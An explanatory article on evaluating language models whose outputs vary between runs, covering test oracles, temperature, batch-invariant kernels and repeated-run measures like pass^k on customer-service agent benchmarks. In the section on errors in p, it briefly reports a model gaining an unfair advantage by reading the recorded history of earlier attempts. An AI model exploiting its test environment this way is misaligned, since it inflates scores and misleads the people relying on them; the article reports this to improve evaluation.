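# Evaluating language-model outputs that vary between runs, under realistic conditions

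## What has to be measured when outputs vary

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. Companies build chatbots, customer-service assistants and programming tools on such models, and they need to know how good the results are. To evaluate a system, evaluators give it a set of requests, score its outputs and summarise the scores. Engineers have tested software in roughly this way for decades, but two assumptions that made this easy do not hold for language models. The same request can produce different outputs on different occasions, which researchers call nondeterminism, and many requests have no single right answer, only better and worse ones.

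### How a language model writes

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. From the text so far, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "so long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. If the software draws "all", it adds that token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next position, where "the" now has 0.77 and "your" 0.17. This process repeats until the answer is complete.

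The probability of a sequence of tokens is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. The continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, about 0.34, while "all your" has 0.44 × 0.17, about 0.07. An answer of several hundred tokens is one path through a tree with a vast number of branches, and because every token becomes part of the input for the next one, an early difference can change everything after it. For a given request x, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible outputs y. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) uses the usual notation for this distribution, p(y | x), read as "the probability of y given x".

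A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Before it arrives at probabilities, the model computes a raw score s(w) for each token w, and a lecture from the University of Washington gives the rule that turns the scores into probabilities:

P(w) = exp(s(w) / T) ÷ Σ exp(s(w′) / T), where the sum runs over all tokens w′ and T is the temperature.

If the textbook's four probabilities are the values at T = 1, the gaps between them widen at T = 0.5, where "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.58 and "that" falls from 0.08 to 0.02. The gaps narrow at T = 2, where "all" is 0.35 and "that" is 0.15. T = 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software treats it as a special case and always picks the most likely token.

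The same lecture shows how these choices affect the continuation of "The city of Paris is". Always taking the likeliest token yields "the capital of France". Unrestricted sampling can yield "accordion Tuesday gravel", and sampling from only the likelier tokens yields "known for its stunning architecture". The second output is plainly bad, but which of the other two is better depends on the use. A geography pupil would want the first, while a travel brochure writer would want the third.

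### The test oracle problem

An ordinary software test compares one output with one expected value. For example, to test a function that adds 20% tax to a price, a programmer gives it 50 and checks that it returns 60. If the test passes today, it will pass tomorrow, as long as nobody changes the code.

Chrome for Developers' *Introducing AI Evals* describes an imaginary web tool. A user enters a company's name, its audience and the desired mood, and a language model returns a motto and a colour palette. The same request made twice can produce two different mottos. Both may be good, or one may be dull and the other off-brand, and there is no correct motto to compare them with. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) names four properties that together make such outputs hard to test: outputs are open-ended, several responses to one input can be valid, small changes of context matter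 a great deal, and the system is nondeterministic. People asked to label the outputs may not even agree on what counts as correct.

Software engineers called the underlying difficulty the test oracle problem long before language models existed. The problem is how to tell a program's correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input. A test oracle is a procedure that makes this distinction, and "a test is only as good as its oracle" (*LLM-Based Test Oracles*, 2026). *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to William Howden in 1978.

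The survey's formal definitions are also useful for language models. A strict oracle is a function that returns true or false. Barr and colleagues also define a looser kind that returns any number from 0 to 1, mainly for cases where the oracle can give only a probability that the behaviour is acceptable. People who score language models use the same range differently, to record how good an answer is. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. Both definitions refer to a "ground truth" that always returns the right result, which Barr and colleagues concede nobody can know except in trivial cases. When no automatic oracle is adequate, a person judges the output as a last resort.

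Metamorphic testing partly avoids the problem by checking how outputs relate to each other. For example, a tester can check that squaring 3 and squaring −3 give the same result without knowing what that result should be. Similarly, a tester can reword a question and check that the answer doesn't change. Terragni recommends this method because one such rule can serve for millions of automatically generated tests without anyone labelling an answer. However, it measures only consistency, so a system that gives the same wrong answer to every wording of a question passes.

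Nondeterminism makes testing harder, even with a perfect oracle. Correctness is often "distributional rather than point-valued" for agents, which are language models that take actions through software tools (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*). The same test can pass on one run and fail on the next even though the system hasn't changed. A system that succeeds four times in five will usually pass a single test, so one pass is not enough to distinguish it from a system that never fails.

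### Expected quality

So the thing to measure is an average. Stating it exactly takes a little vocabulary. A scenario is one situation that an evaluator puts to the system, with its input, tools and context. A run is one attempt by the system at one scenario. A grader is whatever turns the output of a run into a score: a program, a language model or a person. (Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* has "task" for scenario and "trial" for run.) Expected quality is then

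Q = Σ D(x) · p(y | x) · g(x, y), where the sum runs over all scenarios x and all outputs y.

D is the distribution of scenarios, meaning how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. p(y | x) is the probability that the system produces output y in scenario x, and g(x, y) is the grader's score for that output, usually a number from 0 to 1. The quantity to measure is the average score over scenarios drawn from D and over the outputs the system might produce in each, weighted by their probability. For an agent, y has to include what the system did as well as what it wrote.

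Nobody can compute that sum in full. The practical version, given in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), is to collect K answers to each of N questions, score them and report the mean of the N × K scores.

Imagine an assistant that handles refunds for an online shop. The grader looks in the shop's records after each run and gives 1 if the refund is right and 0 if it is not. Customers bring three kinds of request. On simple returns the assistant succeeds in 95% of runs, on partial refunds in 80%, and on disputed deliveries in 40%. Simple returns make up 70% of real traffic, partial refunds 25% and disputes 5%. Its expected quality is

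0.70 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.885, or 88.5%.

Suppose instead that the shop's engineers write a test set with equal numbers of each kind. The same assistant scores (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.40) ÷ 3, or 71.7%. If they forget to include disputes and keep the other two kinds in their real proportions, it scores 91.1%. Running the test a million times would not help, because more runs only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

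Wang splits the variance of a score, the usual measure of spread, into a part due to differences between questions and a part due to differences between answers to the same question. If all requests of one kind are equally hard, the refund assistant's variance is 0.102, of which 0.017 comes from differences between scenarios and 0.085 from random differences between runs of the same scenario. Repeating runs averages out the second part, but only adding scenarios can reduce the first.

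The average of 88.5% fairly summarizes what customers experience, but it hides the fact that the assistant fails more often than it succeeds when a delivery is disputed. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends mean accuracy for measuring typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. A shop that cares about disputes should report the results for them separately.

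### Getting D, g and p wrong

D is the easiest of the three to get wrong, because test sets seldom come from the stream of real requests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions, and the score as an estimate of performance on that population. NIST's summary *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* points out that people almost never care about the particular items and report the number because they expect it to hold beyond them. But the statistics only carry a score from the sample to the population it represents, and error bars don't measure how much that population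 differs from the one in actual use.

Evaluations therefore need representative conditions, meaning scenarios, users, tools and settings that match those of actual use in kind and frequency. For a customer-facing product, NAAIMES wants prompt format, interaction style and task difficulty to approximate real usage. An unbalanced test set can also harm a system during development. Anthropic describes this risk from its experience of building web search into its chatbot. A team that tests only whether the system searches when it should may end up with one that searches for almost everything, so Anthropic's engineers added questions that the model should answer without searching.

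A faulty grader distorts the score even when the scenarios are perfect. It can reject good work, as did one reported by Anthropic that expected 96.124991… and marked 96.12 as wrong. It can also accept bad work. If a booking assistant says it has booked a flight but the airline's database holds no reservation, a grader that checks only the message will give full marks. The two errors do not generally cancel out. If the refund grader rejected 10% of correct refunds and accepted 20% of failed ones, the assistant's true 88.5% would be measured as 82.0%.

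When scoring is by degrees, an assistant that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund should score higher than one that fails at the first step, and Anthropic advises giving it partial credit. Evaluators must then decide how much credit to give, often using a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. They must also choose a grader. Programs are fast and repeatable but handle nuance poorly. A language model can grade free-form text but is itself nondeterministic, so NAAIMES tells evaluators to check its scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

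Errors in p are harder to notice, because the evaluator seems to be testing the right thing. The value of p depends on both the model and its harness, the software that supplies instructions, tools and memory. The Stanford AIMS Lab therefore treats the two together as the subject of an agent test. A team that tests a model in a bare harness and deploys it in an elaborate one has measured a different p from the one its deployed system has. Leaving files from earlier runs in place also changes p. Anthropic saw its model gain an unfair advantage on some tasks by looking through the recorded history of previous attempts.

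Settings matter in the same way, and their defaults can differ between models. Recent models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request that leaves this setting out runs at medium effort, whereas on the earlier Claude Opus 5 it ran at high. An engineer who leaves it out when comparing the two models is therefore also comparing two effort levels. The company that hosts a model can also affect the results, since hosts may limit the length of text the model can take in or store its numbers at lower precision.

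Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier test scores unless the product will also run at that temperature, because the change can alter the expected score. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly across questions between one third and one. At temperature 1, the expected score is two thirds. At temperature zero, the model always correctly answers the questions on which its chance was above one half and always misses the rest, so the expected score rises to three quarters. That score would not apply to a product that runs at temperature 1. Testers also can't always control the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores.

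In practice, p has to be estimated by sampling, because it can't be worked out by reading the software. Inspecting the implementation code, meaning the program that serves or surrounds the model, does catch some faults. But the probabilities come from the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, and there can be billions of them. In classical software a failing test points to a place in the code, but Terragni observes that with a language model the root cause may lie in the weights instead. Finding out how often the refund assistant succeeds on a disputed delivery therefore means giving it disputed deliveries and counting the successes. Each delivery needs more than one run, even with every setting fixed. NAAIMES warns that outputs still vary at temperature zero, partly because of how a provider's servers batch requests.

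## One request sent a thousand times at temperature zero

In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which shows how large this leftover variation can be. They sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They set the temperature to zero, so the software should have picked the same tokens every time. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

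All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the 103rd, after the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in", where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 answers account for at most 8 of the 80 different texts, so at least 72 came from the larger group, which must have split many more times further on.

Queens is part of New York City, so both continuations are true, and a grader that checks Feynman's birthplace would give all 1,000 answers the same score. Temperature zero should have put all of p(y | x) on one output, but at least 80 outputs had nonzero probability. This variation changes expected quality only if the grader, g, scores those outputs differently.

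### From a rounding error to a different answer

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and drop the rest. With three digits, for example, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,253.4, but the computer stores 1,250. Because it rounds after every addition, the order of the additions can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab gives this example, in which 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros:

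(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the upper sum, 0.1 is too small to register next to such a large number, but it survives in the lower one because the large numbers cancel before it is added. The lab also summed eight numbers whose exact total is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals. Language models commonly run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, so their rounding errors are much larger than those in the example.

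A company that hosts a model processes many users' requests together in a batch, because graphics chips (GPUs) work most efficiently that way. Small programs called kernels do the arithmetic on the chip, including sums of thousands of terms. With a large batch, each of the chip's cores can take one request's whole sum. With a small batch, this would leave most cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds up the partial results. Adding the same terms in a different order changes the rounding. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, which the user can neither see nor control.

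The resulting error is tiny and usually doesn't change which token is most likely, but it can when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the probabilities at a point where two answers to the same question diverged. In one answer, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. A single flip like this can change the rest of the answer, because every later token depends on it.

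In January 2026, Fu, Martínez and colleagues measured these probabilities directly in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They ran each of ten exam questions 50 times in batches with other questions, and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at every step until the answers diverged. They tested four models on four kinds of chip. About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%. Probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly changed, while those between roughly 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably.

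The reason is the rule that converts the model's raw scores into probabilities. The scores vary by about the same amount everywhere. With only two candidate tokens and a difference d between their scores, the leading token has probability p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−d)), and a small change in d changes p by about p(1 − p) times as much. A change of 0.05 in d moves a probability of 50% by 1.25 percentage points, but moves one of 99% by only 0.05 points. A model that is nearly certain of each token will seldom switch to a different one. Longer answers contain more near-ties, where the top two tokens have almost equal scores, and agents that take hundreds of steps encounter more still.

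### Why random thread timing is mostly not to blame

A common explanation also starts from rounding, but attributes the variation to the chip's parallel threads. On this account, the chip adds the results of thousands of threads as they finish, in an unpredictable order. Yuan and colleagues also attribute the order of addition to thread scheduling.

Thinking Machines Lab tested this by multiplying the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU. The results were identical to the last bit, even though the GPU was using floating-point numbers and many threads. A GPU can add results in the order they arrive, using an operation called an atomic add, but programmers rarely need it. A large batch keeps the cores busy without it, and when a sum must be split, the kernel can combine the pieces in a fixed order with little loss of speed. According to the lab, the computation that produces a model's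 next token typically contains no atomic adds.

So if a server received exactly the same batch twice, it would return exactly the same answers. The lab showed where the variation enters by multiplying one row of a matrix on its own and then together with 2,047 other rows. Mathematically, the other rows should not affect the result for the first, but they did, and the difference was the same each time the program ran. An earlier study by Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, fits this account. They found variation in every model they reached through a hosting company, but none when they ran Llama-3-8B on their own chips without the usual speed optimisations.

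Batch size is not quite the whole explanation. Servers reuse stored computation for text that several requests share, and they split long inputs into chunks. Both can change how a request's numbers are grouped. Some kernels also vary between identical runs. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) describes a rerun on one type of Nvidia chip in which only 30% of positions matched exactly. The cause was an attention kernel in Nvidia's cuDNN library, and switching it off made the reruns identical with no loss of speed.

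### The repair and its price

Thinking Machines Lab's solution was to write kernels that are batch-invariant, meaning that they add up a request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. Three operations in the model contain long sums and needed the change:

- **RMSNorm** rescales a list of numbers to a standard size. The new kernel always keeps each request's sum on one core, even when other cores are idle.
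- **Matrix multiplication** accounts for much of the model's arithmetic. The lab compiled one configuration of the kernel and used it for every batch size, at a cost of about 20% in speed against Nvidia's standard library.
- **Attention** combines information from earlier tokens, and it is the hardest case because the text keeps growing and the sum often has to be split. An ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250, with the number of pieces depending on the load. The new one fixes the size of a piece instead, giving three of 256 and one of 232.

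With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, a smaller model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts with the standard software, 55 seconds with a first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after the lab improved the attention kernel.

vLLM and SGLang, the two leading open-source programs for serving models, now offer deterministic modes, but an operator has to switch them on (vLLM, *Batch Invariance*; SGLang, *Deterministic Inference*). *Batch Invariance* describes vLLM's mode as a beta feature and lists the models tested with it, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which introduced SGLang's mode, reported an average slowdown of 34% with two of SGLang's attention kernels and recommended the mode mainly for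 debugging and reproducibility. In its tests, 50 trials with prompts cut from the same long text produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode.

Measurements of how much determinism slows a server vary widely with the model, the load and what the engineers time. *CoRun* (2026) reports that batch-invariant operations can reduce throughput by up to 74%, and proposes padding batches to suitable sizes instead. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM took between 1.6 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard ones. They noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary because the server chooses among these kernels according to the batch. By fixing the few values that determine this choice, they reduced the slowdown to between 4% and 17%. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company,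 built batch-invariant kernels into the software for its own model, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calls the overhead minimal. The overhead is therefore falling, and becoming a weaker reason to leave determinism off.

Customers of the large hosting companies have fewer options. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* describes a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, but promises only a "best effort" at determinism, not a guarantee. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns that answers can still vary when the seed and the reported server configuration are the same. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reports that OpenAI has deprecated the seed in one of its programming interfaces and doesn't offer it in another. Logital AI, a small company, advertises identical outputs for the same prompt and seed, but its marketing is weak evidence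 that it delivers them.

### How far scores move

Atil and colleagues ran five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, at temperature zero with a fixed seed. On some tasks, accuracy in the best run was 5 to 15 percentage points higher than in the worst. Individual answers varied even more than overall accuracy. On 100 college mathematics questions, with five examples in the prompt, GPT-4o answered 88% correctly in at least one of the ten runs but only 44% correctly in all ten. It gave the same final answer all ten times on half of the questions, but it did not write the same text all ten times on any question.

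Those results are from older models on servers that the researchers couldn't inspect. Yuan and colleagues controlled the hardware themselves. They ran four small models at temperature zero under 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The largest effect was on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering. In BF16, its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, which is fewer than three problems because AIME has only 30. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation was about one point, even though more than 90% of the answers diverged at some point.

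Storing and computing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 almost removed the effect. The standard deviation fell to zero on AIME and to 0.12 points on the larger set, where 2.2% of the answers still diverged. Full 32-bit precision doubles memory use and running time, so Yuan and colleagues also offer a version that stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It needs 34% less memory than the full version, and fewer than 3.4% of its answers diverged.

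Xin and colleagues isolated the effect of load, which is the one a user of a busy service would meet. They gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature zero, first 8 at a time, then 64 at a time, then all at once. With standard SGLang, the text changed on 790 problems for Qwen3-30B and on 484 for Llama-3.1-70B. The final answer changed on 33 and 16. Accuracy hardly moved, because some answers changed from wrong to right while others went the opposite way:

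| Model and mode | 8 at a time | 64 at a time | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, standard | 93.71% | 93.93% | 94.01% |
| Qwen3-30B, deterministic | 93.63% | 93.63% | 93.63% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, standard | 94.69% | 94.92% | 94.62% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, deterministic | 94.69% | 94.69% | 94.69% |

A newer hosted model, GPT-5, also had a steady average. GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature, so *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports three runs of it on the same 43 software requirements. The success rate was close to 96% each time, although the number of valid test cases changed between runs for ten of the requirements. These studies suggest that variation at temperature zero is a serious problem for anyone who relies on one particular answer or on a very small test set, but often a minor one for an average over a thousand questions.

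### Would determinism settle the matter?

Determinism would solve some problems. If a deterministic system's score changes after an engineer edits the instructions, the edit caused the change. The engineer can also replay a failed run exactly to look for the reason it failed. Replaying runs is especially useful for faults that come and go with batch size, such as a compiler fault in Claude's software described in a later section. Other researchers with the same set-up can also check a published result bit for bit.

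But repeatable scores can still depend on the software that serves the model. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compares serving programs on school mathematics problems, run in batches of four. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 74.07% with LMDeploy and 78.62% with SGLang, and neither score varied between runs. The 4.55-point gap came entirely from the choice of software, and a tester who used only one of the programs would not have noticed it. With Llama 3.1 8B, the scores from all the programs were within 0.22 points of each other.

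A deterministic model can still give wrong answers. Suppose the online shop from the first section makes its refund assistant deterministic, and the assistant still gets 88.5% of requests right. Each request now either always succeeds or always fails. A customer whose disputed delivery is among the failures will get the same wrong decision on every attempt, whereas before, a second try might have worked.

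A deterministic assistant doesn't make the shop's evaluation easier either. Suppose the engineers draw 100 requests at random from real traffic and run each one once. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one, is 3.2 percentage points for both the old assistant and the deterministic one. Running each request ten times lowers it to 1.6 points for the old assistant. Repeating requests adds no information for the deterministic assistant, so the engineers need 400 different requests to reach 1.6 points.

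Those requests have to differ in small ways as well as large ones, because a deterministic model is still sensitive to its input. If a rounding error can change "Queens" to "New York City", a comma or a politer phrasing may do so too. Real customers will word their requests differently even if the servers add no variation, and the section on wording reports measurements of the effect.

Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling at a temperature above zero, running each question several times and reporting the mean with error bars. Averaging also removes much of the hardware variation. When they sampled 16 answers per AIME problem from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16, the mean accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six set-ups. With 64 answers per problem, it was below 0.4 points. They recommend 32-bit precision for people who can do only a single run at temperature zero.

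Evaluators who control their own servers can make their results repeatable and still sample properly. The deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM also work at temperatures above zero. The same request with the same seed then always gives the same output, while a new seed can give a different one. An evaluator can run every scenario with ten seeds at the temperature the product uses, average the scores, and publish the seeds so that anyone with the same set-up can reproduce the runs.

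## Customer-service agents that must succeed every time

A customer who asks a shop's agent for a refund gets only one run, so the agent's good average doesn't help them if it refunds the wrong item. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a test designed around this concern at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents. An agent with tools and a written policy serves a simulated customer, and the test measures how often the agent succeeds and how often it succeeds several times in a row.

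### One customer, from request to grade

τ-bench has 115 retail scenarios and 50 airline ones. For each business, Yao and colleagues wrote a policy, filled a database with invented records, and programmed tools that read or change it. The retail database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. A second language model, originally GPT-4, plays the customer from an instruction that the agent never sees.

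In one retail scenario, the customer is Mei Davis, who is in debt, sad and says very little. She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she has to choose.

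To succeed, the agent has to find Davis's account from her name and postcode, look up the order, and search the catalogue for the cheapest bed and chair. It then has to work out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, and tell her both figures. Once she confirms, it has to call the return tool with the right order, item and credit card. If the agent makes the exchange first, it can't fix the mistake, because the order can be changed only once.

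When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one the correct return would have produced. It also searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64". The score is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise, regardless of how the agent phrased its replies or what it looked up. Yao and colleagues concede that a bad run can still score 1, for example if the agent makes the return without asking Davis to confirm it.

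Companies that deploy such agents have no correct final database to compare with, so they often have a language-model judge read the conversation instead. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared the two methods on 2,160 conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's grade on only 56.2% of conversations. In 11 conversations the agent made a forbidden change to the database, and the judge passed at least 10 of them. A simple rule that compared whether a change was expected with whether one had happened caught all 11.

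### Counting repeated runs

Davis's scenario can go differently each time because the models playing the agent and the customer can word their messages differently. The database always returns the same result for the same call. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to zero and the customer's to one, so the customer's wording probably causes most of the variation.

Two measures describe what happens over k runs of a scenario. Researchers who study code generation already used pass@k, the probability that at least one of the k runs succeeds. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, then

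pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

With a success rate of 75%, three runs give a pass@3 of 98% and a pass^3 of 42%. With ten runs, pass@10 is above 99.99% and pass^10 is 6%.

Evaluators don't know p, so they estimate both measures from c successes in m runs:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(m − c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The first formula gives the share of all groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs. The eight runs form 56 different groups of three, and 20 of those groups contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 36%. The estimate of pass@3 is 100%, because only two runs failed, so every group of three includes a success.

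Cubing the measured success rate, which would give 42% here, is simpler but gives too high an answer on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the cube by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. The formula with groups is unbiased because each group of k runs has exactly a p^k chance of containing only successes. Evaluators apply the formula to each scenario and then average the results.

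### Two agents with the same average

Suppose a shop tests two agents on ten equally common scenarios. The first succeeds in 80% of runs on every scenario. The second always succeeds on eight scenarios and always fails on the other two.

| Agent | Average | pass@3 | pass^3 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every scenario | 80% | 99% | 51% | 17% |
| Always on eight, never on two | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

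Both agents fail one customer in five, and the average shows this correctly. Pass^k also shows how the failures are spread. The second agent always fails on two kinds of request, so the shop can send those to its staff and rely on the agent for the rest. With the first agent, the shop can't tell which requests to send to staff.

Any agent that averages 80% has a pass^3 between these two values. The original results from 2024 fall between similar limits. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, averaged 61% on the retail scenarios and 35% on the airline ones, and its pass^8 in retail was just under 25%. That pass^8 would have been only 2% if the agent had had the same 61% chance on every scenario, and 61% if it had always succeeded or always failed on each one. So the agent could handle some requests almost every time but was inconsistent on many others.

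Yao and colleagues also read 36 failed retail runs in which the agent was at fault. In 55% of them, the agent gave the customer wrong information or entered the wrong details when using a tool. In 25% it took the wrong kind of action, often because it missed a rule, and in 19% it did only part of what the customer wanted. When they removed the policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its retail score fell by only 4.4 points, while its airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The retail rules are close to common sense, so a good retail score is weak evidence that an agent can follow a company's more unusual rules.

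### When one success is enough

Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* that people who evaluate agents should rarely use pass@k, because almost anything looks good when k is large enough. Brooker's example is a 20-sided die that has to land on one particular number, which succeeds on 5% of rolls but has a pass@100 of 99.4%. Someone who tries an agent ten times and gets one good result will consider it junk, and people often need several steps in a row to work. Brooker therefore considers pass^k a much better measure of what users experience.

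The "mostly" in the title allows for simple tasks where an evaluator can reliably check the results and no person has to deal with the failures. Programming often fits this description, because an agent can write ten versions of a function and automatic tests can discard the ones that don't work. Anthropic similarly recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents that have to be consistent.

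How well the exception works depends on the checker. Suppose a system with a 5% success rate makes 100 attempts, of which 5 are right and 95 wrong. If the checker accepts every right attempt and 2% of the wrong ones, about two of the seven attempts it accepts will be wrong. A refund agent's attempts also change a customer's account, so the shop would have to run them on copies of its database. It would still need a checker that can identify the right refund.

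### Harder tests and newer agents

Agents have since become much better at this kind of task. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a telecoms business in which the customer also has tools, so the agent has to guide them through fixing their phone. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 98.2% on the telecoms tasks and 88.9% in retail. The retail figure isn't strictly comparable with GPT-4o's 61%, because Anthropic used a newer model as the customer and gave the agent extra instructions about its known weaknesses.

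Sierra's *τ³-Bench* then made the test harder by adding banking scenarios and spoken conversations. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes the banking scenarios, in which the rules are spread over 698 documents. Some tools appear only in those documents, so the agent has to find them before using them. An average scenario needs about 19 documents and 10 tool calls. In March 2026 the best agent, which used GPT-5.2, scored 25.5%, and no agent had a pass^4 above 13.4%. When the researchers gave the agents exactly the right documents, the best score rose to only 39.7%, so most of the difficulty lay in applying the rules.

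In the spoken test, simulated callers have accents, background noise and poor connections, and they interrupt the agent. Voice agents succeeded on 26% to 38% of these scenarios, while text agents that reason before answering reached about 85%. Sierra traces many of the failures to the start of the call, when an agent that mishears a name or an email address can't confirm who the customer is. Newer models have come out since Sierra published these scores.

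Later tests also focus on what the agent did. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026) covers 555 tasks in nine kinds of business. An agent passes a task only if it passes every check, which can include checks on records it should have left alone. Sixteen systems scored between 64% and 84% in October 2026. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes Microsoft's ThinkingBox, which also grades the records that agents leave behind, across twenty runs.

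*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI system can build a customer-service agent rather than act as one. The system is given a business's records, some existing code and a client with requirements. The agents that Claude Opus 5 built succeeded in 23.9% of conversations with simulated customers, compared with 82.2% for a reference solution by human experts.

### Reliability as something separate from ability

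A low pass^k doesn't reveal whether an agent is erratic or simply weak. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, try to separate the two with twelve metrics, which they group under four headings taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- **Consistency** is whether repeated runs end the same way, follow similar steps and cost about the same.
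- **Robustness** is how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
- **Predictability** is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success.
- **Safety** is how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm results.

To measure outcome consistency, they take the success rate p on each scenario, calculate (2p − 1)², and average over scenarios. The result is 0 if the agent succeeds half the time on every scenario, and 1 if each scenario always has the same outcome. Of the shop's two agents above, the one with an 80% success rate on every scenario gets 0.36 and the other gets 1. An agent that always fails also gets 1, because the metric is designed to exclude ability. The measured value tends to be too high when there are few runs. With five runs, as in this study, an agent with a 50% chance of success on every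 scenario would average 0.2 instead of 0.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 of τ-bench's airline scenarios. Overall reliability rose moderately on the airline scenarios and hardly at all on the general-assistant tasks, while accuracy improved much more. Outcome consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order.

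Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. In the original airline scenarios, GPT-5.2 lost no accuracy to tool failures, but rewording the instructions cut its accuracy to 84% of its usual level, according to the *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page of the Princeton project's online results.

Recent models also broke fewer rules. The most common violations were wrong charges or refunds. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average. They ran the models at temperature zero where they could, so they may have overestimated the reliability of products that run at higher temperatures.

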